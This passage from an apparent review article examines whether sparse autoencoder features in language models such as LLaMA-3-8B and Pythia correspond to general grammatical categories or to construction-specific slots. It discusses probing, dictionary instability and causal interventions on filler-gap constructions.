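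Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the identity of the word plays a minor role, but the result for the embeddings makes this hard to accept. The embedding of *drink* is the same in *a drink* and *they drink*, so a probe trained on embeddings has no information about the rest of the sentence. It still did as well as the probe trained on sparse features from layer 30. The results with random classes rule out pure memorisation, but the sparse features may mostly record which class a word usually belongs to.

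The original activations at layer 30 reduced the error rate from 12% to 8%, presumably because they include information about context that the probe could not recover from the sparse features.

UD's classes mostly describe how a word behaves in general, so a feature that tracks a word's usual class will match them well. A construction-specific category depends on the slot the word fills, and overall accuracy is a poor test of whether features represent slots. GUM has 234 uses of *after*, less than 0.1% of the text. A probe given only the embedding must assign them all the same class, so it can get at most 139 of them right, or 59%, but this would barely lower its overall accuracy. Scoring only words with several classes, such as *after*, *drink* and *like*, would be more informative. The sparse features could be better than the embeddings on these words and worse on others.

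Word identity also complicates the sizes of the groups. The warning from Bondielli and colleagues that closed classes may have small groups only because they have few word forms is sensible, but their results for other layers suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

| Features in the group | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
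| Adpositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |

The words in GUM are the same at every layer, yet adpositions require about six times as many features as nouns at layer 2 and half as many at layer 30. Broad features may explain why nouns require so few at layer 2. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found early-layer features that track content words as a whole, and a few features like these could cover the nouns without separating them from verbs. In LLaMA-3-8B, average distinctiveness rises from 0.15 at layer 2 to 0.32 at layer 15, which fits this explanation.

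### Which overlaps could decide between the views?

Bondielli and colleagues found that the strongest overlaps between groups are far from random. But most have an explanation that both sides of the dispute can accept, so the overlap between two whole classes is weak evidence for either side. Breaking the overlap down by word and by slot could provide stronger evidence.

| Overlap | Explanation that both views accept | More informative result |
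|---|---|---|
| Adpositions and subordinating conjunctions | *After* and *since* belong to both classes | The same features are active on *with* and *although*, which are not in both classes |
| Nouns and verbs | *Drink* can be either | Noun features are active on *the drink* but not on *they drink* |
| Adjectives and nouns | The two often occur together | Adjective features are active on *stone* in *a stone wall* but not in *a heavy stone* |

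The overlap between adpositions and subordinating conjunctions does not show whether categories are general or construction-specific. If the overlap is limited to words like *after*, the features may represent only those words. If it extends to *with* and *although*, it would support the Cambridge grammar's broad class of prepositions, which is also a general category.

The overlap between nouns and verbs also does not distinguish between the two views if it comes from words like *drink*. Features that are active on *drink* only when it is a noun would show that the model uses context, as expected under both views. To decide between the views, researchers would have to check whether *drink*, like *blicket* in the test with made-up nouns, activates the same features in several noun slots.

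The overlap between adjectives and nouns is the most promising of the three. A feature active on *tall* in *the tall woman* and on *stone* in *a stone wall*, but not on *tall* in *Heather is tall*, would match the modifier slot rather than either word class. Croft would expect such a feature. A defender of general categories could answer that it represents the function of modifying a noun, which UD records as a relation, and that other features represent the word class. This reply would fail if no feature or group of features with a common effect connected the two uses of *tall*.

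Some of the overlap may come from the model predicting the next word rather than classifying the current one. Bondielli and colleagues found features from the adjective group active in *There is a dog*, which has no adjective. Layer 30 is close to the output, where the model prepares its prediction of the next word, and an adjective could easily follow *a*, so a feature active on a determiner could reflect an expected adjective. Interjections have a different problem, because GUM gives this label to words such as *like*, *well* and *God* in some contexts, so features for their other uses will also be active.

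### Finding features with pairs of sentences

Researchers can also look for features without relying on a treebank. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese. They range from the past tense, passives and cleft sentences (*it was Jack who left*) to metaphor and politeness. For each phenomenon, the researchers wrote 50 sentences that contain it and edited each one as little as possible to remove it, for example by replacing *is eaten* with *eats*. They then looked for features in Llama-3.1-8B that were on in the original sentence and off in the edited one.

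Let $Z^{(1)}$ be 1 if a feature is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, and $Z^{(0)}$ be 1 if it is on in the edited sentence. Jing and colleagues define two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \Pr[Z^{(1)} = 1 \mid Z^{(0)} = 0], \qquad \mathrm{PN} = \Pr[Z^{(0)} = 0 \mid Z^{(1)} = 1]$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is high if adding the phenomenon usually switches the feature on, and the probability of necessity (PN) is high if removing the phenomenon usually switches the feature off. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. For each phenomenon, GPT-4o examined the ten features with the highest combined scores and selected those that seemed to represent it. Across four sample layers, the features selected for English syntax averaged 0.79 for PS, 0.87 for PN and 0.82 for the combined score.

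These scores ignore pairs in which a feature is on only in the sentence without the phenomenon. Suppose that happens in 38 of the 50 pairs. In another 10, the feature is on only in the sentence with the phenomenon, as expected. In the last two pairs, it is off in both sentences of one and on in both sentences of the other. PS and PN are both 10/11, or 0.91, though the feature is a better sign that the phenomenon is absent. GPT-4o would probably have rejected a feature like this despite its high scores.

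In practice, each edit also changes particular words. Replacing *is eaten* with *eats* removes a participle as well as a passive, so a feature for participles could score as highly as one for the passive. Adding *has eaten* to the comparison would separate the two, because it has a participle but isn't passive. The scores also come from short, specially written pairs, so they don't measure how often the feature is active in ordinary text for other reasons.

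Jing and colleagues also changed the activations of some features and had GPT-4o judge the effect, because people could not easily see the effect of changing a single feature. Strengthening features for linking verbs made linking verbs more prominent in 52% of outputs, compared with 24% for random features. Switching them off made linking verbs less prominent in 48% of outputs, compared with 40% for random features. With 50 outputs per condition, the second difference could easily be due to chance.

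Features for passives and clefts would suit construction grammar, but they would also be compatible with general categories. Defenders of general categories accept that English has passives, and a model could represent passives as well as a general class of nouns. To favour one view, a study would have to test whether nouns in passives activate the same noun features as nouns elsewhere.

### Mismatches without a dictionary

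Researchers found similar mismatches in BERT before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to the question, which makes the dictionaries a less obvious cause of the mismatches in sparse features.

In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) checked how often BERT's attention heads linked the right pair of words for each dependency relation. One head connected adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and another connected them to nouns further away. Averaging up to four heads raised the accuracy for subjects from 63% to 76%. Some heads also covered several relations, such as those linking adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners to the words they depend on.

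Limisiewicz and colleagues adjusted UD to fit the model better, for instance by making the copula the head in *cat is an animal* and treating *there* as the subject in *there is a spoon*. Without these changes, the figure for subjects would have been 70% instead of 76%, so the labels accounted for part of the mismatch. The split by distance is harder to explain linguistically, because an adjective two words before a noun modifies it in the same way as one four words before it.

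Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked for relations in a model trained on 104 languages. They used a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between two words' vectors, after multiplication by $B$, approximates the number of links between the words in the UD tree. For each pair of linked words, they then calculated

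$$v = B(h_{\text{head}} - h_{\text{dependent}})$$

where $h$ is the model's vector for a word, and plotted these differences in two dimensions. The probe had learned from the shapes of the trees without seeing the names of the relations, so it could not have memorised the labels. Even so, the points formed clusters that largely agreed with UD's relations and contained examples from several languages. There were some systematic differences:

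| Words | Treatment in UD | Clusters in multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives that modify nouns | One relation | Separate clusters before and after the noun |
| Determiners | One relation | Separate clusters for definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives |
| Direct and indirect objects | Two relations | One cluster |
| Negative words such as *not* | With other adverbs | A cluster of their own |
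| Modifiers of the verb such as *from the room* | One relation | With subjects near the start of the sentence, otherwise with objects |

Two of these mismatches disappear under another version of the labels. The first version of UD had a separate relation for negation, which the second version dropped. Croft and Nivre have since proposed treating indirect objects as a subtype of object, which would fit the single cluster. The last row suggests that the model also relied on word order, since English subjects usually come at the start of a sentence. Chi and colleagues identified the clusters by eye and did not measure their agreement with UD. They also acknowledge that the plots do not show whether the model uses these distinctions.

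*Representation of syntax in LLMs* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026) measured how well structural probes recover each of 42 relations from a scheme older than UD. It tested five models, from BERT to GPT-J-6B, on English newspaper text. A relation's score is the share of its links that appear in the tree the probe reconstructs. Scores were high for parts of fixed expressions and for passive auxiliaries, and lowest for relations between clauses, such as the link between *burned* and *forgot* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*.

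Two properties of a relation explain much of the variation. The first is the distance between the two words. The second is the diversity of the heads, which Vigneaux and colleagues measure as

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's links that have the word $x$ as head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of $x$ and $y$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Four equally common and completely unrelated heads give $H$ = 2, while four heads with identical vectors give $H$ = 0. For BERT, the predicted score is

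$$1.045 - 0.252\,\mu - 0.082\,H + 0.163\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average logarithm of the distance and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Doubling every distance lowers the predicted score by about 17 percentage points, and raising $H$ by 1 lowers it by about 8. The formula accounts for 74% of the variation between relations.

Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of diversity as a sign that the models' representation of syntax depends on particular words and is less abstract than the relations linguists define. This fits the usage-based expectation that speakers learn a pattern most easily from similar examples. But the effect could also come from the probe, which has to fit every relation with one matrix. Other results in the study fit general categories better. The probes did almost equally well on objects of verbs and objects of prepositions, which occur in different constructions.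 Similar scores do not show that the model represents the two alike, though, because a probe can score equally well on relations that are represented differently.

The three studies show that a poor dictionary cannot be the only source of mismatches. They do not rule out flaws in the dictionary used for LLaMA-3-8B, because they examined other models and mostly concern relations, not word classes.

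### Comparisons that are still rare or missing

Most of the evidence is about English. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in language models, and 69% of them tested only English. Of the studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between kinds of phenomena, although the models' performance did differ by phenomenon. Graichen and colleagues see this as further support for the view that a successful probe is weak evidence of how well a model uses the information.

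Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked beyond English in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They used UD treebanks in 23 languages to train probes for properties such as number, gender and tense. For each property in each language, they listed the 32 sparse features with the most influence on the probe. The lists for the same property in different languages overlapped by up to 50%, which for two lists means about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The lists for different properties overlapped much less, by 13.9% on average.

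The common features in these results may represent meanings and not a common grammatical category, because plural number and past tense have similar meanings across languages. The results therefore do not settle whether languages share categories. Brinkmann and colleagues also summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence before training the probes, so their results cannot show whether a feature picks out the same kinds of words in each language. Across 24 matched phenomena in English and Chinese, Jing and colleagues found more overlap in meaning and language use than in word forms and syntax.

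Most work has compared sparse features with word classes and morphological properties. There seem to be no studies that score sparse features against constituents such as verb phrases, which have no UD label, or against the full set of UD relations.

No study appears to score sparse features against an inventory of constructions and their slots, either. The phenomena in *LinguaLens* come closest to such an inventory, but they have no labels for slots. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses labels that combine a position with a word, such as *actor* as the subject. Those labels cannot show whether a feature covers all the words that fill a slot.

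Researchers could start with the constructions that Weissweiler and colleagues labelled in UD treebanks. They may also be able to use a larger inventory, since *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (Beuls, 2026) describes a way to learn grammars with tens of thousands of constructions from text annotated for meaning.

Such a test would have to allow for many slots being rare. Suppose a text has 1,000 nouns, 50 of which are subjects of passives, and a feature fires on 45 of those 50 and on 95 of the other nouns. It is nine times as likely to fire on a passive subject as on another noun, but its precision for "passive subject" is only 45/140, or 0.32. Its F1 is 0.47 for "passive subject" and 0.25 for "noun", so the construction-specific label matches better, though neither score is high.

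A large inventory would also produce some accidental matches, because 10,000 constructions and 131,072 features make more than a billion pairs to compare. Researchers would need to choose the best feature for each slot using one set of sentences, then score it on other sentences with different words. They should do the same for the general categories, or the larger inventory would have an unfair advantage.

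## Evidence about the dictionaries: do sparse autoencoders find the model's own units?

Comparisons with treebank labels usually treat the features in one dictionary as the model's own units. Another dictionary for the same model may contain different features, so a mismatch could come from the autoencoder alone. Researchers have tested whether the features depend on the autoencoder by varying its dictionary size, random starting weights and encoder design. They have also trained autoencoders on data whose structure they knew.

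### Larger dictionaries contain different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse features form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made up of features that cannot be broken down into simpler ones. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

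To find out whether the smaller dictionaries left anything out, they "stitched" dictionaries together by adding a feature from a larger one to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the stitched version counted it twice. They could usually predict the result from the cosine similarity between the new feature's direction $u$ and the closest direction $v$ in the smaller dictionary:

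$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a feature for *make sure*. A grammatical feature that seems to be missing may therefore appear in a larger dictionary.

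Leask and colleagues then treated the 49,152 directions of one dictionary as data and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild them from 2,304 features, using about four for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital *E*. Many features have simpler parts, but those parts do not fully account for them, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

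As the example of *teachers* showed, the sparsity penalty can favour combined features, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. The number of "noun features" can therefore grow with the dictionary even though the model stays the same. Suppose a model records four kinds of noun meaning (people, objects, places and ideas) separately from number (singular and plural). A small dictionary can describe every noun with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can have a feature for each of the eight combinations, with only one active at a time. If the model also records three genders, describing every noun takes nine separate features or 24 combined ones.

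Bondielli and colleagues therefore needed 34 features to cover the nouns partly because their dictionary had 131,072 features. Comparing word classes within one dictionary is safer than interpreting the count for one class, but the ratio between classes could also change with dictionary size. A larger dictionary can split a class with many different words, such as nouns, into more features than a class with few.

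### Why a general feature can disappear

A dictionary may also fail to include features for both a general category and a narrower one within it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studied the optimal solutions to the standard training problem with a sparsity penalty. In such a solution, no feature is active only when another one is. Since every labrador is a dog, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" feature that fires on all dogs and a "labrador" feature.

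The same applies to "noun" and "noun that is the subject of a passive". The penalty favours a dedicated feature for passive subjects, and the noun feature then switches off when that feature is active. If narrow features replaced the noun feature on 70% of nouns, the noun feature would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.30.

Dorrell's proof concerns an idealised autoencoder with a sparsity penalty and does not cover the design that keeps the $k$ largest activations. Dorrell also tested 3,700 features from a real dictionary for GPT-2 Small on the kind of text used in training, and no pair broke the proof's condition.

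This makes it hard to test the usage-based view that speakers know both abstract and specific constructions. A model could represent both while the dictionary showed only the specific ones. Narrow noun features are also weak evidence for strictly construction-specific categories if the sparsity penalty would produce such features anyway.

### Different starting weights give different features

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same part of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For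 LLaMA-3-8B, with a dictionary about as large as the one Bondielli and colleagues used, 30% were shared.

Some grammatical features appeared in both Pythia dictionaries. One that fired on adverbs of frequency, such as *often* and *sometimes*, had a nearly identical counterpart. But another feature in the first dictionary fired on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its closest counterpart in the second had a similarity of only 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short words between clauses. This was so even though the first feature's description predicted its activity well. Whether a linguist reported a feature for articles in legal prose could therefore depend on which dictionary they used.

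The amount of disagreement depends on the design. Leask and colleagues, who used a sparsity penalty, found close counterparts for 94% of features when they compared dictionaries of the same size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several designs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

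| Design | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Separate learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Keeps the $k$ largest activations | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

A stable dictionary can still be wrong, since a method can make the same mistake every time. The design with the sparsity penalty, the most stable in the table, was the one that failed to find the word classes in Menon and colleagues' artificial English.

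Stability also depends on $k$, the number of features that can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with $k$ = 64 and 56% with $k$ = 128, but almost none with $k$ = 256. Measurements of a single dictionary also predicted fairly well which features were stable, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linguist with only one dictionary could use such measurements to set aside the noun features least likely to reappear.

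### Partly random dictionaries and untrained models

Good scores do not show that an autoencoder has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries in which they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction close to a random starting point. They compared these with fully trained dictionaries on real language models:

| Test | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
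|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results mean that a feature can match a known concept moderately well even if its decoder direction has hardly moved from a random start. A partly random dictionary would therefore be a useful control in studies of word classes. The results do not mean that learning makes no difference, because the rest of each dictionary still learned from the data.

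When some features in their artificial data were much more frequent than others, as in real text, the dictionaries recovered almost only the most frequent ones, yet still explained 71% of the variance. If dictionaries trained on real models also favour frequent features, they are more likely to miss a feature for passive subjects than one for nouns in general. In that case, the lack of a feature for a rare slot is weak evidence against construction-specific categories.

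Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead, training autoencoders on versions of Pythia with random weights. They then had another model describe the features and test the descriptions. For the larger models, the descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well with random weights as with trained ones. But at every layer of the random models, features tended to fire on one token or a few, while in trained models the features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens.

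A feature that fires only on *the* could match "determiner" even in a model that has learned nothing about English. A match with "noun" would be more surprising, because *lamp* and *idea* have unrelated vectors when the input embeddings are random. It could still happen without learned grammar, because even a random network mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feature that detected a preceding *the* would fire on many nouns.

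One of the randomised versions kept the trained embeddings. If a noun feature appeared in that version but not in a fully random model, it would probably come from what the model had learned about individual words rather than from how it processes sentences.

Stability is a better guide than description quality to whether features are the model's own units. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the feature descriptions could still score highly.

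### Each design assumes a shape for categories

An autoencoder can also miss a category that the model represents clearly. *Projecting Assumptions* explains this by looking at the set of activation vectors on which a feature can fire. In the design with a sparsity penalty, a feature with encoder weights $w$ and offset $b$ fires when

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

which covers everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model places verbs, nouns and adverbs along a line, at 1, 2 and 3. A feature that fires above 1.5 includes the adverbs as well as the nouns, and one that fires below 2.5 includes the verbs. If the classes are equally common, either feature has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67 for "noun". The model has kept the three classes apart, but no single feature can isolate the middle one.

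The design that keeps the $k$ largest activations allows more flexible boundaries because features compete. But it gives every token the same number of active features, which suits categories that all vary along about the same number of dimensions. In a test on five artificial categories with between 6 and 126 dimensions each, it reconstructed a category well only when $k$ was larger than the category's number of dimensions.

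Both problems appeared in the study's small models trained on Menon and colleagues' artificial English. The word classes formed clusters, but they differed in how many dimensions they varied along and in how well a flat boundary separated them. In autoencoders with a sparsity penalty or learned thresholds, each word class reached its best F1 at a different level of sparsity, so no single setting was best for all classes. SpaDE, whose features respond to how close a vector is to a stored point, was the design that matched the classes perfectly. Even SpaDE can divide a category into smaller clusters if it is too sparse.

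The results suggest that Bondielli and colleagues may also have needed 81 features for adjectives and only 34 for nouns because adjectives vary along more dimensions in LLaMA-3-8B, without being a less unified class. A linear probe, which also draws a flat boundary, can help test such explanations. If the probe separates nouns from everything else in the original activations and no sparse feature does, the flat boundary does not explain the failure to match.

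### Recovering words in known positions

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tested autoencoders on real models using sentences with a known structure. Each sentence followed the pattern of *the actor will see the chef*, with five possible verbs and 77 possible occupations for the subject and object. Each target concept paired a word with a position, such as *actor* as the subject. For each concept, the study measured how often the matching feature was more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so chance is 50%.

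| Model | Ordinary dictionary | Supervised dictionary | Dictionary built from word and position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The first three models represent whole texts as vectors, and the last three generate text. The supervised dictionaries outperformed the ordinary ones by margins ranging from less than two percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B to 27 for ModernBERT. Both kinds were given the same activations, so missing information does not explain the gap. For the models that generate text, the gap was less than six points, which suggests that unsupervised training does not always hide a known structure.

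The last column comes from a mathematical description of the model's activations. It assumes that the model has a vector $f$ for each word and a vector $r$ for each position, and combines them in the activation vector $h$:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every number in $f$ by every number in $r$. The vec operation puts the products in one list, which the learned matrix $W$ and offset $b$ turn into an activation vector. The word *actor* has the same $f$ as a subject and as an object, and all subjects have the same $r$.

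A dictionary built from this description has one feature for *actor* as the subject and another for *actor* as the object. They look construction-specific, but both come from a single vector for *actor* and general vectors for the two positions. Comparing their directions might not reveal this. Before the model applies $W$, the similarity of the two combinations depends on the positions:

$$(f \otimes r) \cdot (f \otimes r') = (f \cdot f)(r \cdot r')$$

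This is zero if $r$ and $r'$ are perpendicular, even though the word is the same. So finding separate features for different slots doesn't rule out a general category. But the dictionaries were given only one sentence pattern, so their scores cannot show whether a model uses the same vector for the subjects of active and passive sentences.

### What remains stable

Features can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A linguist might find a small dictionary better for finding broad classes and a large one better for narrow patterns, as long as they don't treat either as a complete list of the model's units.

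Groups of features can also be more stable than their members. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same activations. The unstable features had different directions in different dictionaries, but as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in each one. Many sets of directions can describe the same region, just as any location on a flat map can be described by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest.

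Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 20 features in a plane and let 80 others point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about 25% of dictionaries. If a model represents nouns in a region of several dimensions, one dictionary might divide that region into people and objects and another might divide it differently. A linguist would then do better to ask whether the noun features of different dictionaries cover the same region.

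Grammatical features may be among the more stable ones. Automatic descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, syntactic roles and constructions, while those of unstable features tended to mention capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of descriptions of stable features and 4% of descriptions of unstable ones. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

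Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that models have basic features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, dictionaries recover the most common of these first and add rarer ones as dictionary size increases. In two models that represent whole texts as vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a counterpart in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data.

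Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also found that a broad feature can disappear and return as the dictionary grows. The F1 of a feature that tracked an initial *a* fell, then rose again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused it. Dorrell, by contrast, concludes that features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, but studied training with a sparsity penalty rather than a fixed limit on active features.

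If Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are right about basic features, and their results extend to individual words, their defence of dictionaries poses a problem for general categories. Nouns are very common, so a basic noun feature should be among the first that a dictionary recovers. If no noun feature appeared at any dictionary size with a suitable limit, that would be evidence that the model has no single direction for nouns, though it could still represent them in a region of several dimensions.

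### Which mismatches could come from the autoencoder alone?

An autoencoder alone could cause all five kinds of mismatch, even if neither the model's grammar nor the treebank contributed, though it could cause some more easily than others. Dictionary size affects several of them. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a dictionary with too few features has to merge concepts or leave some out, while one with too many has to contain duplicates or features that never fire.

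| Mismatch | How the autoencoder could cause it | Result that would make this less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Several features divide one category | The sparsity penalty favours combinations such as "plural person" | The same division appears with other sizes, designs and starting weights |
| One feature covers several categories | The dictionary is too small, or a flat boundary cannot separate the categories | The categories stay together in larger dictionaries and other designs |
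| A feature cuts across categories | A small dictionary groups words by their spelling | The feature survives in larger dictionaries |
| Activation is graded | A narrower feature takes over part of the activation on some words | Different dictionaries rank the words in the same order |
| The scheme has no label for a feature | The dictionary combines properties that the model records separately | A second autoencoder cannot break the feature down |

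In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found one that fired on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, grouping them by spelling despite their different meanings. The largest dictionary had separate features for these topics. A feature for words ending in *-ing* could likewise be a result of the dictionary's small size.

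Graded activation can mislead in both directions. An autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest activations sets weaker ones to zero, so it could make a graded category look as if it had a sharp boundary.

The encoder receives only the activation vector, so it can merge or divide the information in that vector but cannot add to it. Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature for the words between a plural subject and its verb fires on many different words, so the activations must carry some information about the subject or the position. A feature like this is harder to attribute to the autoencoder than a division of nouns into people and objects, which the sparsity penalty could produce even if the model had a single general category. A control with random weights could show whether the model had to learn to represent the information about the subject or position.

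## Evidence from interventions and learning: are mechanisms shared across constructions?

A sparse feature can match a treebank label and still play no part in what the model does, as with the adjective feature that Menon and colleagues found. In a causal intervention, researchers change part of the model's activity and measure the effect on its predictions, which directly tests whether the model uses that part. Interventions also bear more closely on the linguists' disagreement over whether constructions share general categories and rules. If they do, one change should have the same effect in every construction where the category or rule applies, but if each construction has its own, a change that works in one should do little in another.

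### One direction and seven constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran this test on sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In *I know who the man liked*, *who* stands for the person liked, so *liked* has no object after it. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty position after *liked* the gap. Many theories treat the link between filler and gap as the same in several constructions, although each construction also has quirks of its own. The study covered seven:

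| Construction | With filler and gap | Without | Next word with / without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question (*know*) | *I know who the man liked* | *I know that the man liked* | full stop / *him* |
| Embedded question (*wonder*) | *I wonder who the man liked* | *I wonder if the man liked* | full stop / *him* |
| Direct question | *Who did the man like* | *Did the man like* | question mark / *him* |
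| Relative clause | *The boy who the man liked* | *The boy and the man liked* | *was* / *him* |
| Cleft | *It was the boy that the man liked* | *It was clear that the man liked* | full stop / *the boy* |
| Pseudo-cleft | *Who the man liked* | *That the man liked* | *was* / *it* |
| Topicalization | *Actually, the boy the man liked* | *Actually, the man liked* | full stop / *the boy* |

They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and got similar results from all three. The figures below are for the smallest model unless stated otherwise.

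Each intervention involves a source sentence, which has a gap, and a base sentence, which does not. At a given layer and word position, the model has an activation vector $s$ for the source and $b$ for the base. The intervention replaces $b$ with

$$b' = b + (s a^\top - b a^\top)\,a$$

Here $a$ is a learned direction of length 1. The product $s a^\top$ is a single number, the position of $s$ along that direction, and $b a^\top$ is the position of $b$. The difference between them is how far the base has to move along $a$, and multiplying it by $a$ gives the vector to add to $b$. For a two-dimensional example, let $a$ = (0.6, 0.8), $s$ = (5, 5) and $b$ = (1, 3). The positions along $a$ are 7 and 3, so the intervention adds $4a$ = (2.4, 3.2) and gives $b'$ = (3.4, 6.2). The base now has the source's position along $a$, and its component at right angles to $a$ is unchanged.

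Boguraev and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the direction $a$ until the intervention tended to make the model continue the base sentence with the source sentence's continuation. They did this separately for every layer and every position from the filler onwards.

Suppose the researchers learn $a$ from embedded questions. A full stop can follow *I know who the man liked*, while *I know that the man liked* needs an object such as *him*. Training finds a direction $a$ such that shifting the activation vector along it makes a full stop more likely after the second sentence. The researchers then apply the same $a$ to clefts. *It was clear that the man liked* also needs an object. They shift its activation vector along $a$ to the position typical of a sentence with a gap. If a full stop becomes more likely here too, a direction learned only from questions also affects clefts.

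Their score measures how far the intervention shifts the odds between the two continuations. Let $y_b$ be the continuation that suits the base and $y_s$ the one that suits the source. If $P$ is the model's probability before the intervention and $P'$ its probability afterwards, the score is

$$\mathrm{ODDS} = \ln\frac{P(y_b)}{P(y_s)} + \ln\frac{P'(y_s)}{P'(y_b)}$$

If *him* is ten times as likely as the full stop before the intervention and the full stop is ten times as likely as *him* afterwards, the score is $\ln 10 + \ln 10$, or about 4.6.

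### Transfer to new constructions

In the main experiment, Boguraev and colleagues learned directions from all the constructions except one and then tested them on the one they had left out. They also varied animacy, meaning whether the filler was a person (*who*, *the boy*) or a thing (*what*, *the chair*). For each position, they took the score from the layer where the intervention worked best. The coefficients of their regression imply these average scores:

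| Position | Familiar construction, same animacy | Familiar construction, other animacy | New construction, same animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| *the* | 3.97 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Noun (*man*) | 2.99 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb (*liked*) | 11.55 | 7.09 | 10.83 | 6.77 |

At the verb, where the model has to predict whether an object follows, the directions kept 94% of their effect in a new construction, a loss that was not statistically significant. Changing the animacy reduced the effect to 61% even in a familiar construction. At the filler, moving to a new construction halved the effect, so the directions at early positions depend more on the particular construction than those at the verb.

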